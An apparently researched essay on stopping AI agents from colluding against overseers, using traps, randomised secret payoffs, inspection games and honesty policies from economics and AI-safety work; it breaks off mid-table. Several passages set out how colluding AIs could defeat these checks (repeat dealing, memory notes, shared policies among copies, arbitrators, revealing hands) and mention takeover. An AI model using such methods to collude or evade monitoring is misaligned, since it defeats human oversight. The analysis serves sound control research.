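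Attacking ratings may disrupt a market less than making deals fail. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested both. When the researchers partly disrupted deliveries, sellers sold fewer goods and earned less. Attacks on seller ratings did not make the market less efficient. Traps are more like failed deliveries, because a receiver that accepts one doesn't get what the sender promised. But disrupting deliveries also helped one seller dominate the market. If traps had the same effect, the remaining collusion would depend heavily on a few trusted partners.

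Two parties can deal repeatedly without a public reputation as long as they can recognise each other. Suppose the first favor proves a partner genuine, and each of ten exchanges with a genuine partner is worth V. Accepting the first offer then brings 10V if the partner is genuine, while the loss from a trap is still L. If V equals L, accepting breaks even when 10/11 (91%) of offers are traps, compared with 50% for a single exchange, so the overseer would need ten traps per genuine offer instead of one.

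Repeat dealing also makes senders more willing to make offers. The sender in the earlier illustration gained 10 from one deal and lost 15 on average from a refusal, so it needed an acceptance rate above 60%. If acceptance leads to ten such deals, the gain is 100, and the sender needs a rate of only 13%. This can remove the caution that makes a sudden collapse possible.

An AI that keeps no memory between tasks can't use this repair, which supports Drexler's advice to use systems without memory. If an agent can keep notes, a note such as "this partner can be trusted" would replace the missing memory. The staff can read or forge such notes, so their value depends on whether the AI can tell that it wrote them. Copies of one model that can predict each other might not need notes, but each would still have to confirm that the message came from a copy and not from the staff.

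Traps may push collusion into closed groups instead of ending it. Akerlof describes village moneylenders in India who could safely lend to people outsiders would have refused, because they knew their clients well. Herley and Florêncio expected the same in cybercrime, where gangs that trusted each other would make most of the money while newcomers and cheats dealt with one another in the open markets. So an overseer can't conclude that collusion has stopped just because open offers disappear.

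The software company could make closed partnerships harder to form by assigning each change to a reviewer picked at random from a large pool and removing the writer's name. An AI that did a favor would then rarely get one in return. But reviewers would lose some useful knowledge of the writer's habits, including its usual mistakes.

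## Blocking deals by giving each party secret payoffs

Traps make an AI doubt that its partner is real. An overseer can also make two real parties doubt the terms of any deal, by privately telling one or both of them their own payoff if it falls through. A party that doesn't know the other's payoff then has to wonder why the other is so willing to settle, like a buyer who asks why somebody is selling a good car cheaply. Economists developed this idea to fight bribery inside organisations.

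### A supervisor who takes bribes

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, set out the standard model. A principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor, or monitor, to watch the agent. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and a production engineer checks a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. If the worker and the engineer can't pay each other, an engineer on a fixed salary has no reason to lie, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

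Hidden payments ruin this arrangement, because the worker can pay the engineer to report fewer faults. If the principal also ties the engineer's pay to the reports, the pair will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money. The reports are then worthless, so the principal gains nothing by hiring an engineer. This is an extreme case. If the principal can observe something related to quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that instead.

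In the code review, the company's staff are the principal, the writing AI is the agent and the reviewer is the supervisor. The writing AI's promise to return the favor counts as a hidden payment. The staff could counter it by always rewarding the reviewer more for reporting than the writing AI could offer for silence, but this may require large rewards. Later papers explore ways to prevent collusion with smaller ones.

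### Random pay for monitors

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, study a principal that varies its monitors' pay and tells each monitor only her own pay. Suppose a factory saves 50 by dumping waste and pays a penalty of 100 if an inspector reports it. Inspectors are paid a premium over what they could earn elsewhere. Their employer detects half of all false reports and fires the inspectors who made them, so taking a bribe costs an inspector half her premium on average. To stop the factory from dumping, an inspector must refuse any bribe below 50, which requires a premium of 100.

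Now suppose the employer pays the premium of 100 to half of its inspectors, chosen at random, and no premium to the rest. The factory can offer 50, which any inspector will accept, but this uses up everything it saves by dumping. Or it can offer a token bribe, which only the inspectors without a premium accept. It then saves 50 but has an even chance of paying the penalty of 100, so it gains nothing on average. Dumping doesn't pay either way, and the average premium has fallen from 100 to 50. The best possible spread of premiums lowers the average to about 31.

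Ortner and Chassang compare this with Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. The officers were like inspectors with a very high premium. An overseer can therefore plant people to receive offers as well as to make them, in which case the person proposing the deal is the one who has doubts about it.

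Secret pay can backfire if monitors already differ in ways that the agent can't see. Suppose inspectors also dislike lying to varying degrees, most of them strongly, and the share who would lie for a bribe of b is (b/100)² when they have no premium to lose. If every inspector stands to lose 20 by taking a bribe, an offer of 60 is worth 40 to her, and 16% accept. If half stand to lose nothing and half stand to lose 40, the employer spends the same amount, but the acceptance rates are 36% and 4%, which average 20%. Ortner and Chassang prove that random pay is worse than fixed pay whenever reluctance follows this kind of pattern, and better when most monitors have little reluctance.

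An overseer would rarely know which pattern its AIs follow. It can't find out by counting reports before and after a change in pay, because a fall in reports could mean either less crime or more bribery. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing monitors who already have different pay. The overseer works out which mix of pay would produce more reports if the agents kept behaving as they do now, then shifts pay slightly toward that mix. Ortner and Chassang prove that this shift reduces crime.

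### When a willing partner is bad news

In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) make the agent's payoff depend on the supervisor's secret as well. In their example, an agent and a supervisor both know the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the agent gains 10 if both of them report the wrong answer. If their reports differ, the principal fines them heavily, so neither will lie alone.

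The principal tosses a coin and shows the result only to the supervisor. If it lands heads, the agent receives 11 and the supervisor pays 5.5 when they tell the truth, while the agent pays 11 and the supervisor receives 5.5 when they both lie. If it lands tails, the payments for truth and lying are swapped. Each party's payments average zero if they tell the truth. The table shows what each would gain by lying instead, including the agent's 10 but before any bribe.

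| Coin | Supervisor's gain from lying | Agent's gain from lying | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11 | −12 | −1 |
| Tails | −11 | 32 | 21 |

After tails, a bribe of 20 would profit both of them. But the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, and a supervisor who has seen heads would gladly accept the same bribe. The agent therefore gains only 10 on average from lying, which is less than the 11 it would have to pay to persuade a supervisor who has seen tails. A smaller bribe attracts only supervisors who have seen heads. The agent loses 12 by lying with them, and they would pay it at most 11 for the deal. So the two can't agree on any price, even though a deal could profit both of them half of the time.

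Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove a general version. The principal can achieve any outcome it could achieve by seeing the supervisor's information directly, even when only the supervisor and the agent have that information and can collude. The principal pays the supervisor nothing on average.

The proof assumes that the parties fix the bribe in advance and can't make it depend on what the principal later pays them. The bonuses and penalties may also have to be large. If the supervisor can't lose money, the principal keeps the average cost low by paying bonuses very rarely, and then the agent's penalty has to grow without limit. The proof shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium that no side deal can break, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the parties collude.

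### The hotel and the poker hands

In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) look for the cheapest scheme that uses no fines and only limited payments. For example, Dave, a developer, expects a £10m profit from a hotel. Ray, the regulator, hires an auditor, Anne, to look for evidence that the hotel would harm local wildlife. If she finds some, Dave may bribe her to destroy it. Ray could prevent this by promising Anne £10.1m for evidence, which is more than the hotel is worth to Dave, but Ray would have to pay her every time she found any.

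Ray instead gives Anne and Dave each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If Anne produces no evidence, the hotel goes ahead and Ray pays nothing. If she produces evidence, he refuses permission and they both reveal their numbers. Whoever has the higher number wins £10.1m, but only if it is at least twice the other number, so 0.8 beats 0.3 but not 0.5. Anne and Dave each win a quarter of the time and nobody wins the other half, so Ray pays £5.05m on average.

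Paying Dave, the developer, even when Anne, the auditor, exposes him gives him a reason to turn down a deal too. Suppose they consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10m evenly. Each would get £5m, compared with an average of £2.525m from revealing it, so the deal looks attractive.

A player with a hand of 1 sees it differently. He wins whenever the other hand is below 0.5, which is half the time, so he expects £5.05m from a showdown and refuses the £5m. In general, a player with hand x wins with probability x/2 and expects £5.05m times x. He refuses if x is above 5/5.05, or about 0.990. (The paper prints 0.991.)

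A player whose hand is exactly 0.990 is now in the same position as the player with a hand of 1 was. His decision matters only if the other player accepts, and players with higher hands no longer do. He beats half of the hands that still accept, those below 0.495, so he refuses as well. The cut-off drops to 0.990², or 0.980, and the argument repeats until every hand refuses.

Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* without going through the rounds. Suppose Anne and Dave each accept the even split with any hand up to some limit. By the calculation above, Anne's limit must be about 1% lower than Dave's, and Dave's about 1% lower than Anne's. These can't both be true, so at least one of them always refuses. A similar argument rules out every other fixed split.

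The number of rounds could matter for an AI that reasons only a few steps ahead. The cut-off is still 0.905 after ten rounds and takes 463 rounds to fall below 0.01. A larger prize would lower it faster. If Ray paid £15m instead of £10.1m, the cut-off would drop by a third each round and fall below 0.02 in ten rounds. The average cost would then be £7.5m.

Ray also has to know what the deal is worth. If the hotel would actually earn £10.2m, an equal split pays each party £5.1m, which is more than someone with even the best hand expects from a showdown. Nobody then has a reason to be the first to refuse, so underestimating the deal's value by 2% is enough to make the scheme fail.

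### Defeating an arbitrator

Anne and Dave might get help from somebody they both trust. In the paper, this is the mafia, which can enforce any agreement they make. It pays each of them £1m in advance and asks what hands they hold. If either has a winning hand, it tells them to let Ray see the evidence, and the winner keeps the prize. If neither does, they hide the evidence and give the mafia the whole £10m.

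Anne and Dave have no reason to lie about their hands, because they keep any prize from Ray and get nothing from the hotel. Each expects £3.525m, £1m more than without the mafia, and the mafia makes £3m on average. Ray still pays £5.05m on average, but half of the hotels that Anne has evidence against go ahead. Two AIs might find an arbitrator more easily than Anne and Dave would, because they could use a short program that both can read.

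Stapenhurst and Clausen repair the scheme by replacing the fixed half with a random fraction. Ray draws another number between 0 and 1, keeps it secret until the showdown, and multiplies the higher hand by it. As before, there is no winner half the time, so the average cost is still £5.05m. But Anne and Dave can no longer tell in advance which hands will win. Any hand above zero now has some chance, so under the mafia's contract each of them would claim to have the best possible hand to force a showdown.

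The mafia would have to pay the parties to be truthful about their secret payoffs. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that, under any contract, these payments would total at least £10.1m for every £10m deal, so the mafia would lose money. This covers any form of bargaining, because the mafia could offer a contract that produces the same outcome as the bargaining. They also prove that any scheme that blocks all such deals without fines must cost at least half of what the deal is worth.

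### More monitors, lower cost

The table gives the lowest average cost of blocking a £10m deal under Stapenhurst and Clausen's assumptions, excluding the small extra amount that breaks ties.

| Who has a secret payoff | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | £10m |
| One party, with two possible payoffs | £7.5m |
| One party, with any range of payoffs | £6.3m |
| Both parties | £5m |
| Five parties | £2m |
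| Ten parties | £1m |

If ten parties split the £10m evenly, each gets £1m, so the player with the best possible hand needs a 10% chance of winning the £10.1m prize to prefer a showdown. The other players then start to refuse for the same reason as before. At most one player wins, and nine times out of ten nobody does, so the average cost falls to £1.01m.

The calculation requires that any one of the ten can stop the deal by reporting. This is simple to arrange if they all see the same evidence, but Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open how to pay them when only some find anything. A company that used ten reviewers for each change would also have to pay for nine extra reviews.

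The agent's prize creates another problem, because it reduces how much he loses if he is caught. Suppose Dave could spend £2m on wildlife habitats to cut the chance that Anne finds evidence from 35% to 10%. This isn't worthwhile for him, because he would get £2.525m on average even if she found evidence. It would be worthwhile if he got nothing in that case. Ray can solve this by dealing Dave worse hands and Anne better ones, so that Dave expects about £2m and Anne about £3m. This raises the total cost by only about 1%.

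A writing AI would have the same incentive. It would do better to write harmful changes if the prize it expected when the reviewer reported one was larger than what it earned from an honest change. The two AIs could even agree to produce violations and collect the prizes. Stapenhurst and Clausen assume that Anne can destroy evidence but not invent it, but AIs that write code can easily create something to report.

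### Would secret payoffs work on AIs?

No published work seems to have tested these schemes on AI agents, so the case for using them depends on whether AIs meet the conditions in the proofs. The AIs must believe that the overseer draws the hands fairly and will pay the prizes. They must also want the prizes, and be unable to prove to each other what hands they have or to commit to ignoring those hands.

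The prizes have to be worth more than the whole deal, and adding monitors makes them rarer but not smaller. An overseer could offer prizes that large if two AIs were trading small favors, but not if they were planning a takeover that would give them everything they wanted. Each AI must also care about its own prize and not just their combined payoff. Copies of one model that share a goal would compare the £10m from the deal with the £5.05m they could expect from a showdown between them, and collude. Traps can still deter such copies, because an AI that accepts a trap has no partner to share anything with.

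Risk aversion also weakens the scheme, because a risk-averse AI prefers a certain bribe to an uncertain prize of similar expected value. Suppose a deal is worth $100 to the pair, and an AI has the risk-averse utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, with α at 0.01 per dollar. A sure $50 has a utility of 0.39 and an even chance of $101 only 0.32, so even an AI with the best hand accepts an even split. The prize would have to be about $155 to make it refuse, which raises the average cost from about $50 to $77. Training AIs to be risk-averse would therefore make traps more effective and secret payoffs less effective. Where the principal controls the payments for silence, Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest reversing the effect by making those payments uncertain instead.

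Anne and Dave could defeat the poker scheme by showing each other their hands. Ray prevents this by giving each a deck of fake hands, so that Dave can't know whether the hand Anne shows him is real. This may not work if one AI can read the other's files or memory and see which hand the other treats as real. Idowu and colleagues recommend limiting agents to messages the task requires and filtering free-form text, which would make such disclosures harder.

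The last condition may be the hardest for AIs to meet. If Anne and Dave both promised not to look at their hands, the unravelling would never start, because each would compare £5m from the deal with £2.525m from a showdown. So Ray must insist that they look. An overseer can put the number in an AI's prompt but can't make the AI act on it. An AI that settles on a policy in advance and keeps to it whatever it learns later behaves as if it had never looked. Von Negenborn and Pollrich similarly require the supervisor to learn its secret before first meeting the agent. Two copies of one model may have acquired a shared policy in training, before the overseer could tell either anything.

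Repeated dealing is a problem even without such a policy. The best hand gains only £50,000 by refusing the even split, and an AI might give that up to be known as a reliable partner. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest assigning auditors at random, as the software company could do with its reviewers. They also assume that the mafia can't punish anyone for refusing a deal. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which studies collusion among AI agents with physical bodies, addresses retaliation by hiding who made a report and who received money for it. It uses deposits instead of secret payoffs, and proves that if the deposit is large enough, any rational agent does better by reporting than by colluding. That proof also assumes that the agents care about the money.

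### Secret payoffs compared with planted offers

Planted offers will usually cost the overseer less than secret payoffs. Suppose two AIs would equally share a deal worth 100, and a receiver that accepts a trap loses 25. The receiver would gain 50 from a genuine deal, twice what it loses to a trap, so the overseer needs two traps for each genuine offer a sender might make. Secret payoffs cost just over 50 for each deal they block. Traps are therefore cheaper if the overseer can stage each one for less than 25, and a trap that is just a note in the code costs almost nothing to write.

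Traps work less well against an AI that has little to lose. With a penalty of 1 instead of 25, the overseer would need 50 traps per genuine offer. The poker scheme never takes anything away, so it could still influence an AI that doesn't mind being retrained or deleted, as long as the AI wants something the overseer can give it.

An overseer that uses secret payoffs also doesn't need to know what a genuine offer looks like, because the poker scheme makes the parties unwilling to agree however they negotiate. But the scheme only works where a monitor has evidence to report, and it doesn't reveal which AIs would have accepted a bribe.

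The overseer has to send a false message to plant an offer, but in the poker scheme it can explain all the rules in advance, keep every promise and withhold only the numbers. This may matter if the overseer also wants AIs to trust its offers of payment. However, the scheme still involves deception, because the fake hands are meant to let the AIs mislead each other. A developer that wants its models to be honest may not want to reward them for bluffing, even against another AI that is trying to arrange a bribe.

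## The overseer's choice: how many traps to run and whether to announce them

Planting traps takes up the overseer's staff time at the very least, and the overseer can stop whenever it likes. A reviewer that knows this has to work out how many traps the overseer would find worth running.

### When traps have to pay for themselves

Suppose the overseer spends c on each trap and gains B from catching an AI reviewer that accepts one. If reviewers accept with probability a, the overseer's average net gain per trap is aB − c. The overseer will plant more traps while this is positive and fewer when it is negative.

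If nobody ever accepts, every trap loses c, so the overseer stops planting them and reviewers start accepting again. Complete deterrence therefore undoes itself.

In equilibrium, both sides must be indifferent. The reviewer accepts some offers and declines others only if the trap share is at its break-even value, q* = V/(V + L). The overseer runs some traps but no more only if aB = c, so the acceptance rate is

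a = c/B.

The penalty doesn't appear in this formula, so if a trap costs 1 and a catch is worth 20, reviewers accept 5% of offers whatever the size of the penalty.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Cost of a trap | Trap share | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 10% | 1% |

When the penalty rises tenfold, reviewers at first accept fewer offers. Traps then catch too few reviewers to be worth the cost, so the overseer runs fewer traps until reviewers go back to accepting 5% of offers. The heavier penalty saves the overseer money but doesn't reduce collusion. Cheaper traps do reduce it, because the overseer will keep running them even when reviewers accept fewer offers.

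Game theorists call this an inspection game. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, analysed it for drivers who may speed and police who may patrol, and his formulas reduce to the two above. He argued that Becker's approach to crime treats the police as a risk that stays the same whatever people do. He called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

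Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about rewards. If obeying the law becomes more attractive, the police patrol less and people offend as often as before. Similarly, making honest work more valuable to an AI would let an overseer run fewer traps but wouldn't reduce collusion. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. That is weak support, since a lack of clear evidence for an effect doesn't rule it out.

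Tsebelis points out that the same rates can arise without anyone choosing at random, among people whose payoffs differ slightly or who repeat whatever gave the higher payoff last time. An acceptance rate of 5% could therefore mean that one AI in 20 accepts and the rest decline.

The model assumes that a trap is worthless to the overseer if the AI refuses it. This may be wrong for a developer, which can use refusals as evidence that its AI is safe. If each refusal is worth 0.5 in the example, the acceptance rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. If each is worth 1 or more, refusals alone justify running traps, so deterring the AI from accepting no longer removes the overseer's reason to run them.

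### The critics' reply

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, raised two objections to Tsebelis's result that penalties don't affect crime. The police can move first by announcing a policy and sticking to it, in which case penalties do affect crime. Even if both sides move at once, the result requires small changes in payoffs and all-or-nothing choices, whereas real drivers choose how fast to go and police choose how many hours to patrol.

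Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties did not affect the crime rate. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, tried to settle the matter with a model of individuals who choose among several levels of spending on, for example, pollution control. The inspectors can't commit to an inspection rate. Franckx found that a small change in fines affects only how often inspectors inspect, but a large one can change which violations people commit.

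The same can happen with collusion. Suppose a reviewer can answer an offer with a small favor or a large one.

| | Gain to the reviewer | Penalty | Break-even trap share | Value of a catch to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 1 | 9 | 10% | 4 |
| Large favor | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20 |

If each trap reduces the overseer's payoff by 1, the trap share settles at 20%. At that share, reviewers would lose on average by doing small favors, and they do large ones 5% of the time. Raising the penalty for a large favor from 16 to 30 lowers the trap share to 12% but doesn't change how often reviewers do favors. Raising it to 76 lowers the break-even share for large favors to 5%, which is below the break-even share for small ones. The trap share then settles at 10%, and reviewers never do large favors but do small ones 25% of the time. The overseer may well prefer this frequent minor collusion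 to the rare serious collusion it replaces.

Penalties can also have unexpected effects when the sender is a strategic player. Spengler (2012) studied a game with a briber, an official and an inspector. A higher penalty for the briber led to fewer bribes, but officials reciprocated so much more often that completed corruption rose. A higher penalty for the official led to more bribes but less completed corruption. If this carried over to AIs, the overseer would do better to raise the penalty for the reviewer than for the writer.

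*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) proposes another solution to the paradox, using evolutionary models with a finite number of players.

### What a commitment changes

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's point about moving first matters most for traps. If the overseer can commit to a trap policy in advance and be believed, it can hold the trap share just above q*, and a reviewer that weighs gains against losses will decline every offer.

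The table compares the two cases when the penalty is nine times the gain. As before, a trap costs 1 and a catch is worth 20. Each genuine deal causes harm of 20.

| Per 100 genuine offers | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | 11 | 12 |
| Genuine offers accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of traps, less the value of catches | 0 | 12 |
| Harm from collusion | 100 | 0 |

The overseer plants only one more trap per 100 genuine offers, and collusion stops. The traps catch nobody and reduce the overseer's payoff by 12, but they prevent harm of 100. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because a penalty of 90 times the gain reduces the number of traps needed to two per 100 genuine offers.

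Research on inspections reached a similar result. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that when the inspector tells the other party its procedure beforehand, the other party obeys the rules under reasonable assumptions. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this approach leadership, which they define as both announcing a strategy and committing to it.

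Tsebelis claimed that his result holds even when the police move first. He argued that if they patrol more than the equilibrium amount, nobody speeds, and the police will then want to cut their patrols. But if the police can still cut their patrols, they have not committed to a patrol level. He was right that they would be tempted to, and the overseer in the table has the same temptation. Once reviewers stop accepting, it could save 12 by cancelling its traps, and a reviewer that expects this will ignore the announcement.

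The overseer could make traps harder to cancel by giving an outside tester a fixed budget for them. It should pay the tester for traps planted rather than AIs caught. Franckx notes that inspectors' careers may depend on how many violators they find, and such inspectors lose interest as soon as deterrence works.

The overseer also has to decide what to promise. Promising a fixed number of traps stops working if genuine offers become ten times more common. Promising a fixed ratio of traps to genuine offers would adjust for this, but the overseer sees few genuine offers and might break the promise without knowing it. The AI also has to believe that the overseer is keeping its promise, which the AI can rarely check.

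### Miceli's optimal number of decoys

Miceli also asks how many decoys the police should run when drug buyers decide whether to go out looking for a dealer. Each extra decoy keeps more buyers at home (the deterrence effect) and causes some who do go out to meet an officer instead of a real dealer (the diversion effect). Diversion prevents a real purchase and saves the cost of investigating it. The police should add decoys until the last one costs as much as it saves.

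Suppose there are 1,000 potential buyers, whose gains from the drugs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Real dealers stand at 100 of the 200 usual places. The sanction is 100, and the police later catch 5% of people who buy from real dealers. If each real purchase costs society 10 and each decoy costs 50, the best number of decoys is 43.

| | No decoys | 43 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who go out | 950 | 520 |
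| Real purchases | 475 | 214 |
| Cost of purchases | 4,750 | 2,140 |
| Cost of decoys | 0 | 2,150 |
| Total cost | 4,750 | 4,290 |

The last decoy keeps ten more buyers at home, about four of whom would have found a real dealer. It also diverts about one purchase by the buyers who still go out. Preventing these five purchases saves 50, which is what the decoy costs.

This solution depends on commitment. If the police decided how many decoys to send out after the buyers had made up their minds, only diversion would count. Even the first decoy would then save only about 24, less than half its cost, so the police would send none. Buyers would expect this and ignore the threat. (Miceli's police gain nothing from an arrest in itself. If they did, they would run some decoys without a commitment, as in the inspection game.)

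Traps do little to divert a reviewer from genuine offers. A buyer who meets an undercover officer posing as a seller has less time to meet a real one, but a reviewer that finds a trap in one file can still receive a genuine note in another. Catching the reviewer prevents later deals only if the overseer then retrains or removes it.

Miceli also finds that police who use more decoys should pursue real crimes harder, because decoys leave fewer crimes to investigate and a higher detection rate then takes fewer resources. Likewise, planting traps should not lead an overseer to investigate real collusion less.

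The best number of traps also depends on what punishment costs. In Miceli's model, fines cost society nothing but jail costs something, so every sting arrest that leads to jail adds to the total. Retraining an AI is more like jail. Miceli also considers mistaken arrests, which he thinks call for fewer traps on balance. The company could make a similar mistake if an AI reviewer approved a change because it had overlooked the planted note, and the staff took its silence for acceptance.

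### Traps that inform and traps that deter

An overseer can use traps to identify AIs that would collude, as well as to discourage collusion. Hay (2005), in *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment*, argues that these two purposes often conflict. Police who want to identify criminals keep a sting secret, because it works only if the target trusts the undercover agent. Police who want to deter crime publicise their stings so that criminals will distrust each other. Marion Barry, the mayor of Washington, warned the city's drug users in 1988 that "the next drug buy may be from a police officer". A few years later, the FBI caught him smoking crack in an unannounced sting.

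An overseer faces the same choice between announcing traps and planting them secretly. If it announces a trap share above q* and the AIs believe it, none of them accepts an offer, so the overseer can't tell an AI that would never collude from one that is waiting for the traps to stop. If it plants traps secretly, AIs that think traps are rare will accept offers, and the traps will expose them. But these AIs will also accept genuine offers until the overseer catches them.

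How much we learn about an AI by catching it depends on the bait. To find the odds that someone who took the bait is a criminal, Hay multiplies the prior odds by the sting's "diagnosticity", which is how many times likelier a criminal is to take the bait than a non-criminal. Diagnosticity is also a likelihood ratio, but it applies to the receiver instead of the offer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AIs would accept the kinds of offers real colluders make. A realistic trap catches 90 of those and 81 of the other 900, so 53% of the AIs it catches would also accept a real colluder's offer. A trap that offers far more than any real colluder could might catch all 100 and 450 of the others, which would lower that share to 18%. Hay gives the example of a man with no history of trafficking who agreed to deal in 20 kilos of cocaine because an agent offered it at a huge discount. The court ruled that the police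 had entrapped him.

Threats also make a sting poor evidence. Hay cites a newspaper report of something very close to a planted collusion offer in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Officers would wake the members of another unit at gunpoint, tell them a coup was under way and ask whether they supported it. The officers shot anyone who said yes. But a loyal member of the unit might also say yes to armed men who seemed to be rebels.

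An overseer could use secret traps first to learn which AIs collude, and announce them later. But the traps may not stay secret for long, because developers publish their experiments and later models may be trained on those publications. Traps meant only to gather information would then also deter collusion, by an amount the overseer doesn't control.

The overseer might also be tempted to bluff. If AIs believe its announcement that it plants 12 traps per 100 genuine offers, it can plant only two and deter collusion just as well. But an AI that discovers the bluff has a reason to doubt whatever else the overseer tells it, including promises of payment.

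### What fake offers do to honest ones

Humans may want to make honest deals with AIs, for example by paying an AI to reveal that it is misaligned. The AI then has to judge whether an offer is real, and the same acceptance rule applies. Suppose the AI would lose 10 by revealing its goals and receive 30 if the humans pay. It should accept if it thinks the chance of payment is above one third. If researchers have made three fake offers for each honest one, that chance is 25%, and the AI refuses. With half as many fake offers, the chance would be 40%, and it would accept.

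Planted collusion offers need not do this damage. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that developers can test AIs with false opportunities to misbehave and still be credible in negotiations, because the two situations are so different. He worries more about experiments that put AIs in every imaginable situation to see what they do. An AI that expects these has reason to doubt any offer of payment. He proposes three policies, which developers could combine:

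- Never deceive AIs about deals. Developers would list the situations in which honest negotiation matters most, and neither lie in them nor stage fake versions of them.
- Choose an "honesty string", a particular piece of text, and never lie to an AI when that text is present.
- Compensate AIs for any harm they suffer by helping humans, especially if somebody deceived them.

Finnveden's list of situations includes paying AIs to monitor other AIs, so the software company could not fake an offer to pay the reviewer for its reports. It could still plant notes that seem to come from a disloyal writer, since he does not object to making AIs distrust offers from criminals or foreign adversaries. But he would not want developers to fake offers from well-meaning outsiders, so the company should not present a trap as an offer from a charity for AI welfare.

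Finnveden applies the policy to past research. He objects to one experiment in the *Sleeper agents* paper because it resembled an honest deal and nobody followed through when the model confessed. He approves of a later experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises, although the prompt had given Claude false information about its training.

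Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. The company would put important true statements between "honesty tags". It would train its models to recognise the tags, and it would filter the tags out of messages from users and internal tools. Only designated administrators could use them. A compliance officer would review each use and publish a quarterly report, and the company would not remove evidence of violations from its training data.

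Some models have to withstand any input an attacker might invent, possibly including false statements between honesty tags. Forethought would let the company test such a model with false tags, but only after training it not to trust them. Finnveden accepts the same trade-off and expects that a developer will rarely need one model to be both this robust and able to trust what it is told. Forethought would also allow experiments on models that don't know about the policy, provided nobody makes them false offers of cooperation. The draft is a rough research note based on a few days' work and doesn't specify how a company would change the rules later.

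Honesty tags would not help AIs collude. Neither a planted note nor a sincere one from the writing AI would carry the tags, so the reviewer would find it just as hard to tell the two apart. The staff could still use the tags when they promised to pay for reports. All this depends on the filter keeping the tags out of AI messages, because an AI that could get them through could make its own messages look like promises from the staff.

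### The strategy-stealing argument

One argument against making deals with AIs is that a dishonest developer can copy anything an honest one does. It can send the same messages, use the same tags and show the AI the same apparent history, then break the deal. If the AI can't tell the two developers apart, the honest one gains nothing from being honest. Planted offers create the same pooling problem, but here the senders are humans.

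The argument is weaker if the imitation is imperfect. A developer that only pretends to have given an AI shares in a company, for example, has probably not gone through the legal steps and may not know which details would expose the lie. Finnveden suggests that companies make their commitments public, because future models will train on the resulting discussion, which would be hard to fake convincingly.

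Imperfect evidence can also be enough for the AI. In the example with three fake offers for each honest one, suppose every honest offer comes with such evidence and only a fifth of the fake ones can match it. An offer with the evidence then has a 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 63%, chance of being honest, well above the one third the AI requires.

A developer can also build a record of keeping its promises, which cheating would ruin. This works less well if the relationship will end soon after the stakes become large, because the developer then has little future trust to lose by cheating on the biggest deal. Even an honest developer may be unable to keep very large promises. Finnveden notes that no company could give an AI most of the world's future resources in exchange for giving up an 80% chance of taking over, and he doesn't expect any deal to help much against an AI with an opportunity that good.

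## Evidence from people: laboratory games and police stings

An overseer might deter collusion without planting traps if each party to a deal feared that the other would report it. Competition authorities rely on this fear when they offer leniency, meaning immunity for the first cartel member to report the others. Economists have tested leniency and penalties on volunteers playing for small sums of money, and police have tried staged offers on actual offenders.

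### Cartels that fear betrayal

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 256 students in Rome. A computer paired the students as rival firms. In each round, the two could form a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. Each then chose a price from 0 to 12 without seeing the other's. If they competed, each would charge 3 and earn 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If one charged 7 while the partner kept to 9, the one who undercut earned 296 and the partner 20.

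A student in a cartel could report it secretly right after choosing a price, or openly once both prices were known. In some versions, the authority also detected cartels at random. Under ordinary fines, a student who reported paid the same fine as their partner. Under leniency, if only one student reported, that student paid nothing and the partner paid the full fine. If both reported, each paid half. After each round, the pair had an 85% chance of playing another.

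The researchers worked out how much trust a cartel needs under each set of rules. A student should keep to the agreed price only if the partner will do the same with a probability of at least

β = D/(D + S).

Here a student gains S by keeping to the agreement instead of cheating if the partner keeps to it, and gains D by cheating if the partner cheats too.

This example assumes that cheats charge 7 and that the pair compete for the rest of the game once anyone has cheated. A pair plays 6.67 rounds on average, so an honest cartel is worth 1,200 points to each member. Cheating an honest partner earns 296 at once and 567 from later competition, so S is 337. If the partner cheats, a student who also cheats earns 171 instead of 20, so D is 151 and β is 31%.

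Under leniency, a student who cheats on the cartel also reports it. Another student who also cheats and reports then pays half the fine instead of all of it. With a fine of 1,000, this adds 500 to D and raises β to 66%.

For each set of rules, the table gives β and the share of occasions on which students who weren't already in a cartel tried to form one. Some of these shares come from adding up the differences Bigoni and colleagues report.

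| Rules | Fine | Outside detection | Trust needed (β) | Attempts to form a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | None | None | 31% | About 77% |
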